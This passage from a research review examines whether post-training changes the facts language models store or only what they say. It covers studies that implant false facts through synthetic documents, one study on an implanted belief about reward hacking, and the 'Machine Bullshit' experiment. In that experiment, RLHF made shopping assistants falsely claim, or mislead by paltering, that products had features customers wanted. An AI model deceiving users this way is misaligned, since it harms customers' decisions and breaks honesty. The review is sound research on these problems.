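The most convincing results come from events that the model knew little about. For events after its training data ended, the model had no contrary fact to replace, so SDF was adding knowledge. The three recent events that the probes did not flag are better evidence of replacement, but the sample is small. The positive results for the other facts are also hard to interpret, because the probes may have picked up quirks of the documents, which used words expressing surprise more often than web text does.

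Low rank limited the implanting of facts less than short training did. When Slocum and colleagues reduced the adapters from rank 64 to rank 1, one pass over the documents implanted the facts much less successfully, but ten passes worked well. This fits the estimates of adapter capacity, which are well above what a story of a few paragraphs requires.

These experiments support the claim that a low-rank update can coherently change a group of related facts, at least plausible ones. They are less informative about small updates, since a low-rank update can still be large.

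### Later tests of implanted facts

In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), Sutradhar and Roger later examined implanted facts with a different internal measure, which doesn't rely on a trained truth probe. They used a "Jacobian lens", which estimates the words that a middle-layer activation makes more likely in the final output, and counted how often words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in this reading while the model processed a claim.

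The count was high when the original Qwen3-8B processed false claims. In an SDF model, the count was low for the false claim it had been trained on but high for other false claims. This suggests that the training changed how the model processes that claim without weakening its general ability to recognise falsehoods.

As a side effect, however, the SDF models became worse at telling real entities from made-up ones, such as the "Ondari River", when asked whether something was real or fictional. Their scores on mathematics, science and general-knowledge benchmarks stayed about the same, so such benchmarks can miss this kind of change.

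Sutradhar and Roger also trained a single model on documents about thousands of false facts, with the relevant fact in a marked place in the prompt before each document. They wanted the model to treat any claim in that place as its own knowledge, even one it had not seen in training. On simple questions about new claims, the original model did this in 9 percent of its answers, and the model trained on 10,000 facts did it in 86 percent.

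This model didn't have to store the new claims, because the prompt supplied them. Its training changed how it treats a claim in a particular position in the prompt. Fine-tuning can therefore change what a model treats as fact without teaching it the fact. However, this model was easier to persuade to abandon a claim than one trained on documents about it.

Implanted beliefs can also fail to change the effects of later training. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) examined an implanted belief about reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how a task is graded. It used tests adapted from Slocum and colleagues and added a check of whether the model judged examples of its own reward hacking more favourably. The implanted belief did not prevent training on reward hacking from causing broader misalignment.

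### Unfamiliar facts in ordinary fine-tuning

Editing and SDF deliberately target a fact. Developers don't usually do this in post-training, but their SFT data may contain facts the base model never learned. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a base model from Google's PaLM 2 family to study the effect of such facts.

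They first sorted questions by how well the base model could answer them. For each question they used ten different prompts, each with four worked examples, and collected the model's most probable answers and random samples. They called a fact "highly known" if the most probable answer was right with every prompt, "maybe known" if it was right with only some prompts, "weakly known" if only random samples were ever right, and "unknown" if the model never gave the right answer.

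The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Accuracy on new questions was usually best after 5 to 10 passes over the data, when the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown examples from the data made almost no difference to accuracy at that point.

After 50 passes, further training had taught the model to answer every training question but had made it worse at questions it used to answer correctly. The table shows percentage accuracy on test questions after training on only one kind of fact.

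| Facts in the training data | All questions, best point | All questions, 50 passes | Highly known facts, best point | Highly known facts, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Maybe known | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Weakly known | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

Long training on highly known or maybe known facts did little damage, so the number of passes alone can't explain the loss. Weakly known facts did substantial damage, though less than unknown ones. A simple formula fitted to all the runs summarises the pattern:

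```
accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share of data: known facts learned)
                - 8.3 × (share of data: unknown facts learned)
```

If half of the training data is known and half is unknown, a model that has learned only the known half should score about 40.6 percent. If it then learns the unknown half too, its expected score falls to 36.4 percent.

Gekhman and colleagues concluded that models get most of their factual knowledge from pretraining and that fine-tuning mainly teaches them to use it better. That agrees with the superficial alignment hypothesis, at least when training stops early. But their results after 50 passes show that fine-tuning can also make well-known facts much harder for a model to recall.

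### Lost facts or a new habit of guessing?

A model might give more wrong answers after such training because it has learned to guess. Later research suggests that changes to its representations also contribute. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) treats the problem as forgetting, and counts a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model answered the question correctly before fine-tuning. It reports that the representations of people, places and other entities outside the training data drifted. When the training data contained only facts the model already knew, its performance on other facts remained stable.

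The paper explains this with the idea of associative memory that also underlies ROME. New facts disturb stored facts with overlapping representations, just as the toy edit changed the output for the similar landmark. Self-distillation, which trains the model to stay close to its own earlier predictions, reduced both the drift and the forgetting. This makes interference a plausible cause, though self-distillation also restrains the model's answers directly.

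*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes an earlier finding that after a model learns a new fact, the words of the answer become more probable even in unrelated contexts.

Fine-tuning on more examples can make a model worse at answering factual questions. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested five Llama 2 and Llama 3 models on such questions. Models fine-tuned on 1,920 examples did up to 14 percent worse than those fine-tuned on 240. The paper also reports that up to 90 percent of the parameter updates contributed nothing to the models' knowledge. Undoing these updates sometimes improved the answers, so they could interfere with recalling facts.

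### Does this happen when developers make an assistant?

Ordinary post-training rarely resembles the experiments that implanted false facts most successfully. SDF usually needed 2,000 to 10,000 documents about a false fact, or 1 to 5 million tokens, to implant it. An instruction dataset covers thousands of subjects and is unlikely to contain that much text about any one false claim. Gekhman and colleagues produced the worst forgetting with 50 passes over the SFT data, which is more than developers usually make.

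Fine-tuning can change facts that its data never mention. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) reports that most combinations of model, editing method and training lost edits after edited models were fine-tuned on unrelated common-sense questions, though a few did not. In the most extreme case, the editing method AlphaEdit had written 1,000 facts into a Llama 2 model, and LoRA fine-tuning reduced the share of successful edits from 93 to 50 percent. Facts learned in pretraining are probably more durable, because they appeared in many contexts during training and may be stored in several layers.

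The evidence that ordinary post-training coherently replaces facts is therefore weak. There is better evidence that it can damage recall of existing facts, especially when training continues until the model has memorised many unfamiliar ones. To find out how often this happens in released assistants, researchers could sort the facts in an SFT dataset by whether the base model knew them, then test whether the assistant does worse on known facts that closely resemble the unfamiliar ones.

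## Can stated answers change while the represented facts stay the same?

A model's stated answers can change a lot while the facts it represents stay the same. A well-chosen prompt can make a base model answer about as well as an assistant without changing any weights. Much of post-training's effect on conversation looks similar to the effect of such a prompt, but post-training also improves reasoning in ways that a new style doesn't easily explain. Changing only a model's stated answers can still make it less truthful. In one experiment, RLHF taught models to make false claims about products, apparently without making their representations of the products less accurate.

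If post-training is shallow, the base model and the assistant should agree on the content of an answer and differ mainly in wording. A short prompt should also get the base model to do most of what the assistant does, because the base model already has the abilities. Both predictions would probably still hold for an assistant with a few hundred altered facts.

### Where an assistant's words differ from its base model's

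Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared base models and assistants one token at a time. (This Lin is not the author of *TruthfulQA*.) Their method has three steps:

1. Ask the assistant a question and record its answer, always taking the most probable next token.
2. At each position in the answer, give the base model the question and everything the assistant has written so far.
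3. Find where the assistant's next token ranks among the base model's predictions.

On 1,000 test prompts, the assistant's token was the base model's top choice at 77.7 percent of positions and among its top three at 92.2 percent. In each of the three pairs of models tested, all with about 7 billion parameters, about 5 to 8 percent of the tokens fell outside the top three.

Many of these tokens were stylistic, such as "Thank", "However", "sorry" and the start of "Remember". In an answer about the Chihuahua, the two models agreed on the breed's name and on details such as its weight and length. They also disagreed less as an answer went on. Lin and colleagues conclude that the knowledge in an assistant's answers comes mostly from the base model.

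The percentages probably make the two models look more alike than they are. The base model is given the assistant's preceding words at every step, so it never has to reach the answer by itself. Many tokens, such as the second half of a long word, are also easy for any competent model to predict, so even two unrelated models would agree on them. We would need to measure how often unrelated models agree to know how much of the 77.7 percent reflects shared knowledge.

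A few tokens can also decide whether an answer is true. In a 200-token answer, 7.8 percent is about 16 tokens. When Lin and colleagues asked whether Facebook had changed its name, the instruct version of Mistral-7B said no, while the prompted base model correctly gave the new name, Meta. Once the instruct model has written "No", the base model might well predict the rest of the false sentence. The method would then count a wrong fact as a single changed token.

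### A prompt can do much of the same work

The same researchers also tried to turn base models into assistants without further training. They used the same prompt, URIAL, for every question. It consists of general instructions and three example conversations, about 1,000 tokens in all. The example answers are polite, well organised and careful about safety. GPT-4 scored the models' answers from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including factuality, and ChatGPT scored safety on a separate set of prompts.

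| Model | Factuality | Average of six scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B base, plain template | 3.14 | 2.90 |
| Llama-2-7B base, URIAL | 4.16 | 4.33 |
| Llama-2-7B chat | 4.26 | 4.47 |
| Llama-2-70B base, plain template | 3.78 | 3.33 |
| Llama-2-70B base, URIAL | 4.65 | 4.74 |
| Llama-2-70B chat | 4.54 | 4.67 |
| Mistral-7B base, URIAL | 4.50 | 4.63 |
| Mistral-7B instruct | 4.29 | 4.44 |

The URIAL prompt raised Llama-2-7B's factuality score by a full point, almost to the level of the chat version. The model's weights were the same with and without it, so the model can't have gained any stored facts. This directly shows that stated answers can improve while stored knowledge stays fixed.

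Some of the gain may have little to do with facts. With a poor prompt, a base model often repeats the question or invents new ones, and GPT-4 may give such answers a low factuality score even if they contain no false statement. The prompted models were weak at mathematics and programming, where Lin and colleagues say training may still be necessary.

Fine-tuning can also make answers worse. The researchers suggest that the Facebook error came from forgetting during SFT. They cite another group's finding that training on one SFT dataset lowered a 13-billion-parameter Llama model's MMLU score from 42.5 to 30.3 percent. Neither result shows whether the models lost the facts or only stopped giving them as answers.

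### Assistants that run on base-model layers

Researchers can put the base model's layers into an instruct model instead of prompting the base model. Wang's shared-layer test did this, and five of the eight instruct models kept more than 94 percent of their score on every benchmark. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on MMLU and on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

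| Instruct model | Layers replaced | MMLU before | MMLU after | ARC before | ARC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 of 28 | 72.9 | 74.1 | 51.0 | 51.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 of 32 | 67.7 | 65.0 | 51.7 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 of 36 | 65.5 | 65.0 | 48.1 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24 of 24 | 45.8 | 46.7 | 33.9 | 32.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 of 32 | 61.1 | 61.5 | 59.3 | 51.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5 of 28 | 62.3 | 61.0 | 46.1 | 46.9 |
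| Gemma-2-2B | 12 of 26 | 56.9 | 51.7 | 50.9 | 50.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 6 of 16 | 48.3 | 39.9 | 37.8 | 36.1 |

In the first five rows, the swap removes the whole update to the layers, so these are nearly base models. They still do about as well on MMLU, which suggests that the base layers already hold most of the knowledge this exam tests.

Llama-3.2-3B counts as one of the five successes, but its scores come from a run that replaced only five of its 28 layers, so they don't show that the model can work without its 11 percent update. Wang shared all 28 layers in a separate test of memory use. Llama-3.2-1B lost 8.4 points on MMLU after six layers were swapped, either because post-training had added something useful or because the remaining parts no longer worked together.

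These benchmarks do not test whether a model follows instructions. Wang checked that only briefly, by replacing all the layers in two instruct models and giving each model 12 prompts. Both wrote coherent and factually correct text, but Mistral-7B went back to continuing the prompt instead of following it. A shallow change would produce this pattern, in which the model keeps the facts but stops behaving like an assistant. Twelve prompts are too few to show how often this happens.

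### The shortest program that adapts a model

Vergara-Browne and colleagues put the different kinds of evidence for superficial post-training on one scale. They define the complexity of a task, given a model, like this:

```
complexity of task T at score s, given a model's weights
  =  length of the shortest program that can use the weights
     and scores at least s on T
```

The program's length includes any prompt, training examples or LoRA adapter it contains, but not the model or standard software libraries. The researchers use the model's own predictions to compress the text in a program. If the model gives a token a probability of 1/8, the token takes three bits.

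On this account, the superficial alignment hypothesis is the claim that, given a pretrained model, a short program is enough to perform many tasks that would otherwise be complex. The results support it for some levels of performance. With a program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, the pretrained Olmo3-32B scored 72.2 percent on GSM8K, while none of the three pretrained models scored above 30 percent without a program. A 3,992-bit program raised Olmo3-7B's English-to-French translation score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations.

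The best performance required much longer programs. The pretrained Olmo3-7B needed about 0.6 megabytes to reach its best score on GSM8K and 3 megabytes for its best score on IFEval, which tests instruction following. SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, needed about 6 gigabytes for GSM8K. That is roughly the size of all its weights, so the program was probably a complete fine-tuned copy of the model.

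After post-training, programs longer than about a kilobyte barely improved the scores. Post-training had made good performance much easier to reach. It could have done this by making an existing ability easier to use or by adding missing information to the weights. Post-training also included GSM8K and IFEval training data for both models, which could explain part of the effect.

All these lengths are upper limits, because nobody can prove that a shorter program doesn't exist. They still show that an update can contain much less information than its stored size suggests. BitDelta stores one bit per weight, or about 3 billion bits for SmolLM3, while the researchers' GSM8K training data takes only about 30 million bits. Anyone with the base model, the data and the exact training recipe could rebuild the update, so it can't contain much more information than the data and recipe do.

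Task complexity measures how easily a program can get a behaviour out of a model, and the behaviour need not be truthful. One task could reward saying that a broken mirror brings seven years of bad luck, and another could reward denying it. A prompt of a few words would probably be enough for either. So we can't infer from low complexity which answer the model gives by default, or which one its activations represent as true.

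### Reasoning improves after the style has settled

*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* provides the main evidence that post-training changes more than style. The researchers fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on increasing numbers of examples, up to 7,500 for school mathematics, and had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of error. Formatting errors stopped falling after about 100 examples, but reasoning errors kept falling with more data.

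They also fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on either LIMA's 1,000 general examples or 1,000 examples of the task itself. GPT-4o judged which model's answer to each question was better.

| Training data | Mathematics: correct | Mathematics: preferred | Multi-step questions: correct | Multi-step questions: preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMA | 14.7% | 84.4% | 21% | 20% |
| The task itself | 46.5% | 0.24% | 36% | 57% |

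On mathematics, GPT-4o nearly always preferred the LIMA model, although the other model was right three times as often. This weakens the original evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis, which came from people's preferences between answers. Preference training could go wrong in the same way if the judges reward a pleasant style over a correct answer.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the hypothesis has to specify a level of performance, because some tasks might need a huge amount of information for the last few points even if most of the ability requires little. In their experiments, half a kilobyte produced most of Olmo3-32B's gain on GSM8K, 151 kilobytes took it to 78.4 percent, and much longer programs hardly improved on that. The two sets of results are compatible, since performance can rise quickly at first and then keep rising slowly.

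*Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) extends the comparison to models that go through SFT and then reinforcement learning. It reports that a minimal amount of SFT, teaching only the form of an answer, is enough preparation for reinforcement learning, which then improves the reasoning. The experiments used one small model, OLMo 2 1B, and the paper leaves larger models and other kinds of reasoning to future work.

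A model can reason better without knowing different facts, so *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* also tested new knowledge directly. The researchers collected 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama-3-8B's pretraining data ended. For each event they wrote a direct question, such as which artist had the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify, and an indirect one, such as who that artist's father is.

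| Model | Direct questions correct | Indirect questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 8% | 12% |
| Fine-tuned on older multi-step questions | 32% | 27% |
| Base, then fine-tuned on the events | 65% | 37% |
| Fine-tuned on older multi-step questions, then on the events | 81% | 55% |

The multi-step training contained no information about the events, yet it quadrupled the share of correct direct answers. The model may have become better at guessing, or at using relevant facts it already had. Either way, the base model's score was a poor measure of what it could answer.

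Training on the events then added knowledge. The score on the indirect questions rose from 27 to 55 percent. These questions are a better test than the direct ones, which the model could answer by memorising them because they were part of the training. SFT can therefore teach a model facts that it can use, contrary to the strongest version of the hypothesis.

### Feedback from users can widen the gap

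A base model repeats common errors partly because people do. If post-training makes a model less like a typical writer, it might bring the model's stated answers closer to the facts it represents. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) reports that base models matched human behaviour better than their post-trained versions in almost every direct comparison, and that this gap grew from one generation of Qwen models to the next. But a less human-like model doesn't necessarily give truer answers, because it might instead have learned to write whatever its raters liked.

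*Machine Bullshit* studied models before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. The models acted as shopping assistants for a customer who asked for a particular feature but could see only the prices of three products. The assistant's prompt contained a table of product details hidden from the customer. The researchers varied whether the table listed the cheapest product as having the feature, listed it as lacking the feature, or omitted this information. Another language model then judged whether the assistant had claimed that the cheapest product had the feature.

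| What the table said about the feature | Llama-3-8B before RLHF | After | Llama-2-7B before RLHF | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% | 76.5% | 94.5% |
| Nothing | 20.9% | 84.5% | 22.3% | 79.1% |
| Product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% | 18.8% | 70.9% |

The percentages measure how often the assistant claimed the product had the feature. After RLHF, both models usually made this claim even when the table contradicted it. More than 80 percent of the answers got the top satisfaction rating.

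To find out whether the models had become confused, the researchers asked them about the same features in multiple-choice form and took the probability of the answer as the model's belief. They then calculated a "Bullshit Index":

```
index = 1 - | correlation between belief and claim |
```

Suppose a model gives four statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, and claims that only the first two are true. The correlation between its probabilities and its claims is 0.99, and the index is 0.01. If training makes it also claim that the third statement is true, the correlation falls to 0.65 and the index rises to 0.35, although the probabilities have not changed.

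RLHF raised the index by 0.285, with a 95 percent interval from 0.216 to 0.355. The researchers conclude that the models had stopped reporting the truth more than they had lost track of it. This is consistent with a shallow change for the worse. But the representations might change too, since Ying and colleagues found that truth probes detect sycophantic lies less well in chat models.

The experiment provides limited evidence about stored facts. The product details were in the prompt, so the models didn't have to recall them from pretraining. The models' "beliefs" were measured from their multiple-choice answers, which are also outputs, rather than from their activations. The models already answered like assistants before this RLHF. The training also rewarded satisfaction before customers could find out whether a claim was true, and rewarding accuracy might produce the opposite result.

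The researchers also measured paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression, for example by leaving out a product's main defect. RLHF made paltering more common, and its estimated harm to customers' decisions nearly doubled. A test that only checked each sentence against the model's internal representation of truth would not detect paltering.

### Facts that an assistant represents but does not state

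To study hidden knowledge, Gekhman and colleagues asked three instruct models roughly 1,700 questions about who someone married, who wrote a book, which company made a product, and which record label an artist belonged to. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if it was missing. A linear probe then ranked the answers using the model's activations.

On average, the probe's score was 40 percent higher than the best score based on the output probabilities. A gap of that size would separate an output score of 0.50 from a probe score of 0.70. The gap ranged from 14 percent for Llama-3-8B to 57 percent for Gemma-2-9B.

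For example, they asked Gemma which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and the model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" only 0.01. The probe ranked both correct answers, "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo", above all the wrong ones. For 9 percent of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

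Some of the gap may come from the probe's training. The researchers trained it on labelled answers to other questions of the same four types, while the output scores used no such labels. The probe might have learned to combine information in a way the model never uses to answer.

Running the same test on a base model and its assistant would show whether post-training widens or narrows the gap. The possible results would mean different things:

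| Internal score after post-training | Output score after post-training | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Higher | The model states more of what it represents |
| Same | Lower | The model states less of what it represents |
| Different | Any | The representations may have changed |

The base model would need a good prompt. Otherwise, a higher output score for the assistant might only mean that it had learned to answer questions. Researchers would also have to compare the internal scores fact by fact, not just on average.
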